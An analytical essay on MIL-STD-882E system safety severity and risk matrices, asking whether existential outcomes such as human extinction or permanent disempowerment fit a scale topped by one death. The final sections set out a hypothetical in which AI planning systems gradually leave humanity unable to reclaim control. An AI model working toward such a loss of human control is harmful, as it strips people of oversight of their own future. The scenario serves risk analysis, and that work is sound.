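# Whether existential outcomes fit a severity scale topped by death or system loss

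## The MIL-STD-882E severity scale and what depends on it

System safety is a branch of engineering in which engineers look for ways a machine could accidentally hurt people and try to remove them before anyone uses it. The US military has had a written standard for it since 1969. The current edition is the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), lightly amended in 2023. It covers equipment, infrastructure and software from first design to disposal, and contractors follow it when their contract requires it. On a weapons program, engineers use it to rank dangers and determine which official must sign to accept each one before people are exposed to it.

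The ranking depends on a scale of harm with four categories. The top category, Catastrophic, starts at one death or a $10 million loss and has no upper limit, so it would include both an accident that killed one mechanic and an accident that killed everyone. The lack of an upper limit hardly matters to people who write hazard reports on trucks and missiles, but it does matter when someone wants to place much larger harms on the same scale.

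The largest harms are existential outcomes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002, defining an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Human extinction is the clearest case, but both definitions can also include outcomes that people survive, such as permanent disempowerment, in which they lose control over their collective future.

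### Terms and tables

MIL-STD-882E defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to an accident, such as fuel vapor in a closed bay or a brake line that rubs against a bracket. It calls the accident a mishap, meaning an unintended event or chain of events that kills, injures or sickens people or damages equipment, property or the environment. The scope of that definition matters for outcomes in which nobody dies. Severity is the size of the mishap's potential consequences, probability is the likelihood that the mishap will occur, and risk combines the two. Analysts score each hazard separately, starting with its severity category.

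| Severity category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million up to $10 million |
| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness costing at least one work day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 up to $1 million |
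| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness costing no work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

A mishap is Catastrophic if it meets any one of the criteria. A mishap that could kill somebody qualifies even if it does only $200 of damage, as does one that could destroy a $12 million radar with nobody nearby. The classification depends on what the mishap *could* result in, so the analyst does not have to show that death is the most likely result.

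The standard defines six levels of likelihood. It describes each in words, once for a single item and once for a whole fleet, and an appendix adds example figures.

| Probability level | Over the life of one item | Across a fleet | Example figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | Likely to happen often | Happens continuously | 1 in 10 or more |
| Probable (B) | Will happen several times | Will happen frequently | 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10 |
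| Occasional (C) | Likely to happen at some time | Will happen several times | 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100 |
| Remote (D) | Unlikely but possible | Unlikely, though one can reasonably expect it | 1 in 1,000,000 up to 1 in 1,000 |
| Improbable (E) | So unlikely that one can assume it will not happen | Unlikely but possible | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Eliminated (F) | Cannot happen | Cannot happen | None |

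The verbal descriptions of the probability levels are binding because they are in Section 4, which every contractor under the standard must follow. The numerical figures are in Appendix A, which is guidance. The only number in Section 4 is a remark that Improbable generally means less than one in a million. Under Section 4, representative data on how often a mishap happens are generally preferred, but the verbal descriptions are acceptable where no such data exist. A program must document any numbers it uses.

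A figure like "1 in 1,000" also means nothing without a stated exposure, such as a flight hour, a missile firing, a year of service or a vehicle lifetime. Appendix A lists several options and leaves the choice to the program. The figures also fit the words poorly. A mishap that "will occur several times in the life of an item" cannot have a probability between 1 and 10 percent over that life, so the figures can only match the words if the exposure is much shorter, such as an hour or a year.

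The probability bands also differ in width. Probable and Occasional each span a factor of ten, while Remote spans a factor of a thousand. Improbable covers everything below Remote except Eliminated, which analysts may use only once the hazard itself is gone. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot qualify a mishap as Eliminated, however much they reduce its probability.

The severity category and the probability level together make a code, such as 1A for Catastrophic and Frequent. A matrix then gives each code one of four risk levels.

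| | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) | Eliminated (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | High | High | High | Serious | Medium | Eliminated |
| Critical (2) | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| Marginal (3) | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| Negligible (4) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Eliminated |

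The matrix gives severity some weight of its own, since it never rates a Catastrophic mishap Low. But when a mishap is Improbable, with a probability below one in a million, the first three severity categories are all rated Medium. A lost work day and a death then get the same risk level, so the difference between them no longer affects who has to approve the risk.

### From a hazard to a signature

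Suppose a new armored vehicle has a lithium battery under the crew's seats, and the battery can overheat. That condition is the hazard. The mishap is a fire in the crew compartment, which is Catastrophic because it could kill someone. The analyst doesn't need to work out whether it would kill one soldier or all four. If bench tests point to about one fire per 500 vehicles over a vehicle's whole life, the probability is Occasional by the example figures, so the code is 1C and the risk level is High.

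The engineers now try to reduce the risk, and the standard sets the order in which they consider their options. The best option is to eliminate the hazard through design, here by choosing a battery chemistry that does not burn. If they can't, they consider other design changes, then engineered devices such as an automatic cut-off, then warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective gear come last, and the engineers should avoid relying on those alone if the possible mishap is Catastrophic or Critical.

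If they fit a cut-off and a fire suppressor and the estimate drops to one fire in 20,000 vehicle lifetimes, the code becomes 1D and the risk level Serious. To reach Medium by reducing the probability further, they would have to show another fifty-fold improvement, to below one in a million. Moving the battery outside the armor might be easier. A fire would then destroy a $3 million vehicle but kill no one, so its severity would be Critical and its code 2D, which is Medium.

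An analyst who used the verbal definitions without the figures could have called the original battery Remote, because one fire in 500 lifetimes sounds much more like "unlikely, but possible" than "likely to occur sometime." Its initial risk would then have been Serious, and a less senior official could have accepted the risk.

A separate Department of Defense document, *DoD Instruction 5000.88 Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), specifies who signs to accept a risk. Its three tiers of risk acceptance authority correspond to the matrix as follows.

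| Risk level | Codes | Who accepts the risk | Must the users' representative formally agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B | Component acquisition executive, or the defense acquisition executive | Yes |
| Serious | 1D, 2C, 3A, 3B | An official at program executive officer level | Yes |
| Medium | 1E, 2D, 2E, 3C, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B | Program manager | No |
| Low | 4C, 4D, 4E | Program manager | No |

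The component acquisition executive is the senior buying official of a military department or defense agency, and the defense acquisition executive holds the equivalent post for the whole Department of Defense. A program executive officer oversees a group of related programs, and a program manager runs one. The users' representative comes from the command that will operate the system or, during tests, from the command whose people and equipment are at risk. The representative's rank must be equivalent to the signing official's.

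In the battery case, the most senior official in the chain must sign for the original design, and a middle-tier official must sign for the version with the cut-off. If the battery moves outside the armor, the program manager can sign without anyone else's formal agreement. The program manager still reports on all these risks at technical reviews, but the wider program reviews and the decisions to put a system into service have to address only the Serious and High ones.

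The standard does not prohibit any level of risk, and it sets no maximum probability for a mishap of a given severity. It defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, so even a High risk is allowed if a senior official accepts it. Engineers must reduce risk to the lowest acceptable level, but only within the limits of cost, schedule and performance.

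Of the five Catastrophic codes for hazards that have not been eliminated, only 1E allows the program manager to accept the risk. A hazard is coded 1E rather than 1D if its estimated probability is below one in a million, so that estimate can determine who accepts the risk. The program manager is also responsible for the program's cost and schedule. This arrangement seems tolerable for a battery that others can test repeatedly, but it is harder to defend when nobody has frequency data and the estimate is a judgment.

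The three tiers have stood since at least 2013, and the instruction looks current. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, with entries up to April 2026, shows no version later than November 2020. The job titles, however, have changed. In November 2025, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that the program executive offices would become "portfolio acquisition executives," with authority running directly from the program manager to the portfolio executive (Lopez, 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*). (The department now also calls itself the Department of War.) The Air Force gave all its program executive officers the new title on July 4, 2026. Under its notice, *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (U.S. Air Force, 2026), staff are to treat the two titles as synonyms in its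 acquisition process model until the policy texts are updated.

The old title maps less clearly onto the Army's new positions. Kienzle (2026), in *Portfolio Acquisition Fires Activates Three Capability Program Executives (CPEs)*, describes a new layer of "capability program executives" who work under a portfolio executive. The instruction's phrase "program executive officer-level" could plausibly mean either position. The reorganization affects who signs at the middle tier, but not the number of tiers.

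Authority to approve risks can also move further down the chain of command. A May 2026 U.S. Air Force supplement for the test facilities of its Arnold Engineering Development Complex has its own matrix, which rates as Low every risk that the standard's matrix rates Medium or Low. A squadron commander or director approves these risks, with a review every three years or when the system changes. Read literally, the rule includes a Catastrophic mishap at the Improbable level.

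The severity category has some consequences before anyone estimates a probability. Any function, component or process that could cause a Catastrophic or Critical mishap counts as "safety-critical." For software, engineers combine the severity category with how much control the software has over the system, and the result determines how much analysis and testing the code must undergo. This first assessment leaves out the likelihood of a software-caused mishap (Appendix B).

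### How "system loss" became $10 million

"Death or system loss" is older wording for the top of the scale. It was in use by 1977, when the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882A System Safety Program Requirements* defined Category I as any hazard that "may cause death or system loss." That edition had no dollar figures. Critical meant severe injury, severe occupational illness or major system damage, and Marginal meant minor versions of the same. The standard described the categories as a qualitative measure of the worst potential consequences, and suggested that a program might add "definite transition points" between them.

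The January 1993 edition, MIL-STD-882C, kept death and system loss and added severe environmental damage. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000) replaced "system loss" with a dollar threshold. Its severity table defined Catastrophic as death, permanent total disability, a loss of more than $1 million, or irreversible severe environmental damage that violated a law or regulation. The table was only a suggestion. It was in an appendix, and a contract that cited the standard without further detail bound the contractor only to Section 4.

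In 2012, MIL-STD-882E moved the severity table into Section 4, which made it mandatory, and raised the dollar thresholds, the top one from $1 million to $10 million. It also dropped the reference to law from the environmental criterion, so a significant and irreversible impact now meets the criterion whether or not it is illegal. The foreword lists Eliminated as a new probability level, although the 1977 edition already had one called Impossible.

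Measuring loss in dollars instead of systems can change how an accident is classified. A crash in empty desert that destroys a $4 million drone is Catastrophic under the 1993 wording because the system is lost. It is also Catastrophic under the 2000 wording because the loss is above $1 million. Since 2012, the same crash has been classified as Critical.

Between 1977 and 2012, the drafters added permanent total disability to the top category's human threshold but otherwise left it at one death. The first edition to use dollars set its top threshold at $1 million, and the next raised it to $10 million, presumably because equipment had become more expensive. None of these editions added a category for a hundred deaths, or a million, which is unsurprising in a standard for equipment programs, where a single death already brings in senior officials unless the mishap is very unlikely.

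### Change 1 and revision F

The latest amendment is Change 1, dated September 27, 2023. GlobalSpec's commercial catalog of standards listed it as the active version in June 2026 (*MIL-STD-882E Change 1 Standard Practice System Safety*, 2023). Change 1 carried out the first phase of a department-wide plan to reduce harm to civilians, according to *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), a briefing by two officials in the Pentagon's research and engineering office. In another briefing, DeLuca and Vega describe it as bringing civilian harm objectives into the safety reviews of future weapon systems. Its purpose had little to do with the severity scale.

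Neither account mentions changes to the severity categories, the probability levels or the matrix, and the Air Force's 2026 supplement for its test complex still refers to Medium and Low risks in "Table III" of the amended standard, so the 2012 tables appear unchanged. The catalog's copy of the opening paragraph has one small change. The 2012 version cited only DoDI 5000.02 for the names of the risk acceptance authorities, while the amended version cites the "applicable" instructions in the 5000 series.

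A full revision, MIL-STD-882F, has been under discussion for years. The department decided in February 2021 to form a joint working group on the standard and approved the group's charter that September. In October 2023, Hales presented a plan that included a first draft of revision F (*Civilian Harm Mitigation Response Action Plan & Military-Standard-882E*). A year later, DeLuca and Vega reported that the group had not yet recommended whether to revise the standard, cancel it in favor of one from a non-government body, or replace parts of it with references to such standards. If the department keeps the standard, the Air Force will write revision F in increments and then decide what goes into a revision G.

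By then a technical team had found 62 gaps in the 2012 text and ranked them by priority, and six meetings to review them were scheduled for August to October 2024. The briefing does not list the gaps, so it is unclear whether the team counted the missing upper limit of the Catastrophic category among them. In mid-2026 both the catalog and the Air Force's supplement still referred to Change 1.

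## How the top category treats extinction

Suppose an analyst has to score three hazards on the same program. Hazard A is a worn hoist that could drop its load and kill one mechanic, with a probability of 5 in 1,000. Hazard B could cause human extinction, with a probability of 5 in 10 million. Hazard C could burn out a $100,000 generator with nobody nearby, also with a probability of 5 in 10 million. The figures are made up, and each probability covers the service life of one system.

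| Hazard | Probability | Code | Risk level | Expected loss | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one death | 5 in 1,000 | 1C | High | 0.005 deaths | Component or defense acquisition executive |
| B: human extinction | 5 in 10 million | 1E | Medium | 4,100 deaths | Program manager |
| C: $100,000 of damage | 5 in 10 million | 3E | Medium | 5 cents | Program manager |

Expected deaths are the probability times the number of people who would die. That gives 0.005 for the hoist (hazard A) and, with about 8.2 billion people alive, 4,100 for extinction (hazard B). The matrix ranks extinction two levels lower than the hoist, even though extinction has 820,000 times as many expected deaths. Accepting the hoist hazard requires the signature of one of the department's most senior buying officials and the formal agreement of the users' representative, but the program manager can accept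 the extinction hazard without either.

Nobody can measure a probability like 5 in 10 million for an event that has never happened, so the estimate could be badly wrong. But it would have to be 820,000 times too high before the matrix ranked the two hazards correctly. Their expected deaths are equal when the probability of extinction is about 6 in 10 trillion. The reversal also occurs above the Improbable level. If the probability of extinction were 1 in 2,000, hazard B would have 4.1 million expected deaths, but its code would be 1D, which is Serious and still one level below the hoist.

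One could also doubt that 8.2 billion deaths are 8.2 billion times as bad as one. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argued that probability and outcome are not enough to define a risk, because a rating also depends on how much the decision maker wants to avoid each outcome. Wall, who worked at the Naval Postgraduate School, models this with a function from psychology in which a loss twice as large feels less than twice as bad. The function raises the size of the loss to a power, which studies put between 0.5 and 0.8. If the same function applied to deaths, the 0.5 end would make extinction only about 90,000 times as bad as one death. Hazard B would still come out nine times worse than hazard A. The power would have to drop to about 0.4 for them to tie. (All of this treats extinction as nothing more than a very large number of deaths, which many philosophers dispute.)

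### Two open-ended categories

The gap between hazards B and C is even wider. If each death is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is $41 billion for B and five cents for C, yet the matrix rates both Medium, as it does every Improbable mishap that isn't Negligible. An older edition, MIL-STD-882C, rated an Improbable mishap Medium if it was Catastrophic and Low otherwise, according to the matrix reproduced in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021).

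An analyst may well rate extinction Improbable. Extinction has no frequency data, so under the standard the analyst has to use the verbal descriptions, and "so unlikely, it can be assumed occurrence may not be experienced" is an easy one to choose. Wall also reports that people tend to treat any probability from zero to about 5 percent as zero, so they may not distinguish 1 in 20 from 1 in a trillion. Severity therefore stops affecting the rating at the level where extinction could easily be placed and where the estimate is least reliable.

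This happens because one cell combines two open-ended categories, Catastrophic and Improbable. Catastrophic has no upper limit on severity, so 8.2 billion deaths count the same as one. Improbable has no lower limit on probability short of Eliminated, so a chance of 5 in 10 million counts the same as 5 in 10 quadrillion.

Changing only Catastrophic or only Improbable would not be enough. If the drafters extended the severity scale to extinction but left Improbable alone, the matrix would need a single rating for extinction at every probability below one in a million, although the expected deaths would range from about 8,200 down to practically none. If they divided Improbable into finer levels but left Catastrophic alone, extinction at 5 in 10 million would still get the same rating as one death at that probability, and nobody would want the department's top buying official to have to sign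 for that one death.

Engineers in other fields work with probabilities well below one in a million. Electronics on civil aircraft must keep catastrophic faults to around one in a billion, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023). That primer also reproduces the MIL-STD-882E severity table and matrix as tools for judging AI that helps control aircraft and spacecraft, so their use already extends beyond conventional hardware.

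### Counting the missing categories

The standard's dollar thresholds rise by factors of ten, from $100,000 to $1 million to $10 million. If the pattern continued, the Catastrophic category would end at $100 million, or at ten deaths if one death corresponds to $10 million, as the category's two thresholds suggest. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives a similar severity band as an example, running from 1 to 10 fatalities, with injuries weighted in.

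The next category up would start at 10 deaths, and each later one would start at ten times the previous threshold. Extinction would fall in the ninth new category, which would cover one billion to ten billion deaths. It would also fall in the ninth on the dollar scale, where that category would run from $10 quadrillion to $100 quadrillion. At $10 million each, 8.2 billion deaths come to $82 quadrillion.

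The two counts agree only because a fixed dollar value per death converts one scale into the other. The Department of Defense never sets that value, although its definition of monetary loss includes the cost of injury and illness. By dollars, extinction would fall in the eighth new category at $1 million per death and in the tenth at $100 million. Either way, the scale would need about twice as many new categories as the four it has now.

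The probability scale would also need seven more tenfold levels below one in a million to reach the point where hazard B's expected deaths are no higher than the hoist's.

Krisper gives the European Union's energy labels as an example of a scale whose top category became inadequate. The labels originally ran from A to G. As appliances became more efficient, regulators had to add A+, A++ and A+++ above A, and they eventually rearranged the scale to run from A to G again. A label showing power consumption in watts would not have needed these changes.

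### Cox's analysis of risk matrices

The reversal of hazards A and B is an extreme case of a fault that the risk analyst Tony Cox described in the 2008 paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* Risk matrices were already common by then, and they still are. JPT's *Risk management* summarizes a review in which researchers searched one petroleum engineering database for the term and found 527 papers.

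Cox's simplest objection is range compression, in which a category gives the same score to risks of different sizes. Krisper points out that this affects the largest risks most, because they all fall in the top class even if they are orders of magnitude apart. One death and extinction, for example, differ by almost ten orders of magnitude in the number of people killed.

Cox then asked what a matrix can reliably get right. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on a project management blog, explains his argument. Probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and risk is their product. At minimum, every risk in the top level (red) should be larger than every risk in the bottom level (green), a requirement Cox called weak consistency.

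On a graph with severity on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis, points of equal risk form a curve that falls from left to right. The edges of a risk matrix's cells are horizontal and vertical, so the curve cuts across them.

If a red cell sits immediately to the right of a green one, the equal-risk curve through the middle of their shared edge passes through both cells. Points just above the curve in the green cell then have a higher risk than points just below it in the red cell, which breaks weak consistency. For example, suppose the shared edge is at severity 0.5 and both cells cover probabilities from 0.5 to 1. A green point with severity 0.49 and probability 0.9 has a risk of 0.44, while a red point with severity 0.51 and probability 0.6 has a risk of 0.31. So red and green cells cannot share an edge in a weakly consistent matrix.

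The bottom row and the left column also cannot contain a red cell. If a risk is small enough, the curve of points that share it passes through the green cell in the bottom left corner and every other cell in that row and column. A red cell on that curve would contain points with a lower risk than some points in the green corner.

Cox added two more conditions. Betweenness requires that a small increase in both probability and severity never moves a risk directly from green to red. A two-by-two matrix cannot meet this condition. Consistent coloring requires equal risks to get equal ratings. No grid can do this everywhere, because curves of equal risk slope while cell edges are horizontal or vertical. Cox therefore required it only for red and green.

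Together, the three conditions force the bottom row and left column to be green and keep red out of the row and column next to them. They leave only one possible coloring for a three-color matrix with three or four categories on each side and, according to Krisper, two for a matrix with five.

With the example probability figures, MIL-STD-882E passes Cox's most basic test, weak consistency, which requires every risk in the top level to be larger than every risk in the bottom one. The smallest risk it rates High is an expected loss of $10,000, from either a $10 million loss at 1 in 1,000 or a $1 million loss at 1 in 100. The largest risk it rates Low is just under $1,000, from a loss of nearly $100,000 at nearly 1 in 100. The matrix ranks the extinction hazard below a worn hoist, but this doesn't violate weak consistency because extinction is rated Medium and the test compares only High with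 Low.

Cox allowed for errors like this in the middle levels, since no matrix can avoid them all. One of his examples, which Krisper retells, used the older military matrix. One vehicle leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks count as Frequent, but the one-ounce leak is Negligible in severity and Medium in risk, while the ten-pound leak is Marginal or Critical in severity and High in risk. Over a week, the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds, over five times as much as the large one. The 2012 matrix would still rank the leaks in the wrong order because Frequent is another category with no upper limit, so 840 leaks a week count the same as one.

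A risk matrix ranks smaller risks above larger ones more often when the worst outcomes are also the rarest. Cox showed this with a two-by-two matrix that rates a risk Medium if exactly one of its two scores is high, and Low if neither is. Suppose the cells divide at 0.5, and severity and probability always add up to 0.75. A risk with severity 0.6 and probability 0.15 is rated Medium, and the product of its scores is 0.09. A risk with 0.375 on both is rated Low, and its product is 0.14. Every Medium risk here is smaller than every Low one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

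### Later tests

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested this on twelve real risks, all infections that people can catch from donated blood, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. The rarer infections tended to be more severe, with a rank correlation of −0.81, which is the pattern Cox had warned about.

Vatanpour and colleagues found plenty of range compression, with risks that the matrix rated Low differing by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix never rated a real infection above another that had a greater risk. To get such a reversal, they had to generate four extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these were rated Medium with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while TT virus, a very common infection with very low severity, was rated Low with an estimated risk of 10. They concluded that people should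 keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them.

The study's findings are encouraging for blood banks but provide little information about extinction. Its severity scores ranged from 10 to 100,000, a factor of 10,000. Extinction is 8.2 billion times as harmful as one death, but both fall in the same category.

Matrices can also mislead readers. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomized online experiments with 2,699 participants in total. Matrices did not always work better than plain text, and people understood them better when the labels rose geometrically instead of in even steps. MIL-STD-882E numbers its severity categories from 4 to 1, which does not show that each dollar threshold is ten times the last.

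Krisper would abandon matrices and have analysts estimate a range for each quantity, then simulate the results. For hazard B, the analyst might replace "Improbable" with a range from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000. The expected deaths would then range from 82 to 820,000. That range is enormous, but the official who signs would at least see how little the analyst knows, and even the low end is far above the hoist's 0.005. Simulation can't supply the missing evidence, so if the estimate for extinction is a guess, the result is still a guess, though a more detailed one.

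### The case for an open-ended top category

A defender of the standard can answer much of this criticism well. The matrix is meant for deciding who must sign for a hazard on one program, not for ranking every danger in the world, and only a limited number of people can sign. If one possible death already sends a hazard to the top official, a separate category for a hundred deaths could not send it any higher.

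Extra severity categories would not change who signs off on the risk of a mishap with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. At those probability levels (Frequent, Probable and Occasional), one death already makes the risk High.

The defense also works for most accidents at lower probabilities. The smallest fatal risk the matrix rates High is one death at 1 in 1,000, or 0.001 expected deaths. An Improbable mishap would have to kill more than 1,000 people to exceed that. A truck fire can't kill that many, and neither can the crash of a fully loaded transport plane unless it hits something very crowded. So for nearly everything a system safety engineer will score, the missing upper limit doesn't make the matrix rank an Improbable mishap below a High one with fewer expected deaths.

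Extinction is far worse than the death or system loss that puts an outcome in the top category. At the two probability levels where extinction is most likely to be scored, a single death is rated only a Serious or Medium risk, so it does not get the strictest treatment. A program manager's signature is reasonable for a 5 in 10 million chance of one death, but the same signature is enough for an equal chance of extinction because both outcomes are in the top category.

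The defense also assumes that one program is the right unit for assessing risk. The people at risk from the hoist work around it, and someone from their command can speak for them. Almost everyone hazard B could kill has no connection with the program. Small risks of extinction also add up across programs. If 200 programs each accepted a hazard like B, the combined probability would be about 1 in 10,000. That would be a Serious risk in a single program, but each program manager would sign for only a small share of it. The matrix can't show the combined risk because its ratings can't be added. Vatanpour and colleagues note that the international standard on risk assessment techniques lists this among the limitations of matrices.

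The Department of Defense lets programs change the tables if they get formal approval and base their versions on the originals. A program with a hazard like B could therefore ask for more severity categories. But local versions can also make fewer distinctions, as the Department of the Air Force (2026) supplement for the Arnold test complex does.

Arnold has three risk levels instead of four. The standard's High risks stay High, and the commander of the complex accepts them and reviews them every year. Serious risks become Medium; a group or division head signs for them, and they are reviewed every two years. The standard's Medium risks become Low, so a squadron commander could sign for hazard B. It would have the same rating as a scratch that causes no one to miss a day of work.

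That breaks weak consistency, because the hoist is in the top level with 0.005 expected deaths while extinction is in the bottom level with 4,100. Arnold's version would fail even without extinction if it keeps the standard's dollar thresholds. It also moves Frequent but Negligible losses from Medium to Low, yet a $90,000 loss at even odds has an expected cost of $45,000, more than the smallest High risk. These failures need not worry people who run wind tunnels, since a squadron commander who accepts a one-in-two-million chance of a single death over the life of a test stand is making an ordinary decision.

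The rating affects the safeguards as well as the signature. Under the Department of the Air Force supplement, the most demanding safeguards, which engineers must verify and validate, are mainly for hazards initially rated High or Medium. A hazard initially rated Low would get them only if someone judged them necessary.

The supplement also says that its matrix is not logarithmic on both axes, and that this expresses "hazard aversion." This could answer Cox, because it means nobody intended the ratings to follow probability times severity. But a matrix that expresses aversion to severe hazards should rate extinction higher than its expected deaths would imply, and this one rates it far lower.

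Some of Arnold's other rules make it harder to score hazard B as Improbable. Analysts must state the period that a probability covers, and for harm to people the default is the activity in question or a 30-year system life. A constant probability of 5 in 10 million per hour, over 30 years of continuous operation, comes to about 12 percent, which is Frequent. The supplement lists human error rates of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 for safety-critical tasks, and if one of the main safeguards depends on a person doing something, the analyst can't claim a probability level below Occasional. If hazard B were unlikely only because an operator would step in, its code would therefore be 1C, and the commander of the complex would have to sign.

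Another rule could remove extinction from the analysis. Analysts score the worst *credible* mishap, which the Department of the Air Force defines as one that is reasonable or has historical precedent. Human extinction has no precedent, so the analyst would have to argue that it is reasonable. An analyst who wasn't convinced would record a smaller accident, perhaps one that kills a single technician. If the probability were the same, the code would still be 1E and the same squadron commander would sign.

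## Permanent disempowerment and the definition of a mishap

The matrix rates extinction poorly, but extinction does qualify for a rating because people die. Permanent disempowerment might not qualify if everyone survives it.

Suppose a defense department buys an AI system to plan its budgets and supplies. The system does this better than the staff did, so other ministries and then other governments buy similar ones, and companies start using them to decide whom to hire and what to build. Over thirty years, the people who used to make these decisions retire and nobody trains successors. Officials still sign the plans but can't tell a good one from a bad one. Eventually a new government tries to take the decisions back. Nobody left can draft a budget, and every ministry that might help relies on the same systems, so the government gives up, as does every later government anywhere in the world.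 The change hasn't killed anyone or made anyone ill, and most people are richer than their grandparents were.

An analyst on the original program who foresaw all this might want to record it as a possible mishap. The table compares the scenario with the wording of the Department of Defense standard.

| Wording in the standard | Does the scenario meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Event or series of events" | Yes | A series has no maximum length |
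| "Unintentional" | Probably | Officials chose each handover, but nobody chose the result |
| "Death," "injury" or "occupational illness" | No | Everyone is alive and well |
| "Permanent total disability" | No | No individual is disabled |
| "Damage to or loss of equipment or property" | No | The systems all work |
| "Irreversible significant environmental impact" | Only on a very broad reading | The natural environment is unharmed |
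| "Monetary loss" of at least $10 million | No | Every cost on the standard's list is zero |

In the definition of a mishap, "unintentional" describes the harm, not the actions that led to it, so it shouldn't matter that officials deliberately approved each purchase. But the definition's second sentence extends the term to harmful environmental effects of planned events. The drafters would hardly have needed that sentence if planned events already counted for every kind of harm. The scenario may therefore not qualify as a mishap, since everything in it was planned except the result.

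The same word excludes some versions of the outcome. If a ruling party uses AI systems to make sure nobody can ever vote it out, it intends the result, so the result isn't a mishap, even though everyone else loses just as much control as they would by accident.

"Series of events" is easier to satisfy, but the analyst also has to estimate how likely this system is to cause the mishap. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and describes it as caused by many AI systems, with no single defining event. The defense department's system is one of thousands, and the outcome would probably be the same without it. By the same logic, every program could reasonably leave the outcome out of its hazard log.

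Permanent total disability normally means an injury or illness that leaves a person unable to do any gainful work. People in the disempowerment scenario may have no gainful work because AI systems do it all, but they are not injured or ill.

The standard defines monetary loss as the combined cost of equipment and facility repair or replacement, environmental cleanup, injuries and illnesses, and environmental liabilities, plus any known fines. In the scenario, these total $0. The definition does not include lost income or lost authority.

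Strictly, then, the scenario is not a mishap and gets no code. If the analyst logged it anyway with a loss of $0, its severity category would be Negligible and its risk level would be Low, unless the analyst judged it Probable or Frequent. Extinction, by contrast, is rated Medium even at the Improbable level.

### The most generous reading

The scenario has the best chance of qualifying under the environmental criterion, which covers planned events and distinguishes reversible from irreversible harm. The standard defines an environmental impact as an adverse change "wholly or partially caused by the system or its use," so a system could qualify even if it were one of thousands contributing to the change. If "environment" included the institutions people live under, the scenario would be Catastrophic.

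That stretches the word "environment" a long way. The standard never defines it, but the surrounding text concerns pollution, hazardous materials, clean-up and noise. If the word also covered institutions, it would be hard to limit. For example, it could cover the permanent damage to a town's economy when a nearby army base closes, which nobody expects a system safety engineer to score.

A U.S. Air Force rule for classifying mishaps provides some precedent for counting a lost ability as harm. Under the rule, the permanent loss or degradation of one of a space vehicle's mission capabilities can be a mishap, even if the vehicle is intact. By analogy, a government that can no longer govern has also lost its mission capability. But the rule applies only to space vehicles, and the Air Force had to add it to the department's general definition of a mishap. This suggests that analysts can't assume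 such losses count when a definition doesn't mention them.

A program could also ask for its own version of the tables and add "permanent loss of human control" to the Catastrophic criteria. The clause that allows this covers the severity categories, the probability levels and the matrix, but not the definition of a mishap, which is mandatory. The new criterion would therefore apply only if a listed harm also occurred.

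The standard has a loophole, because it defines severity as the size of a mishap's potential consequences "to include" death, injury, damage and so on, which could mean that the list is incomplete. If officials wreck a $50,000 server while trying to shut the planning system down, that is a mishap, and the analyst could argue that its consequences include the permanent loss of control. But it would be strange for a safety program to count the worst outcome only because somebody broke a server.

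The severity table accounts for permanence only in individual disability and environmental harm, not in harm to organizations or societies. A $9 million loss is Critical whether the owner recovers in a month or never.

### Gradual and accumulative losses

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how something like the scenario could happen. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' labor has a reason to keep them represented, but that reason weakens greatly if the state is funded mainly by taxes on AI profits. AI could also give the state far more influence over culture and behavior, which would make it harder for people to organize and resist. Each loss of citizens' influence then makes the next one easier.

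Kulveit and colleagues argue that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing permanent disempowerment, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. This is a problem for system safety, which examines one system at a time. Every system in the scenario could pass its review because each does what its designers wanted.

They also think disempowerment could end in extinction, because people need a large share of the world's resources to flourish and might lose access to them. The analyst could therefore also log the scenario as the early part of a chain of events that ends in deaths. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* includes a similar chain, in which AI displaces human labor until people can't afford to meet their basic needs. The entry would then be Catastrophic, but only because of the deaths.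 If the analyst decided that the AI-run institutions would keep everyone fed, the scenario would drop out of the log again.

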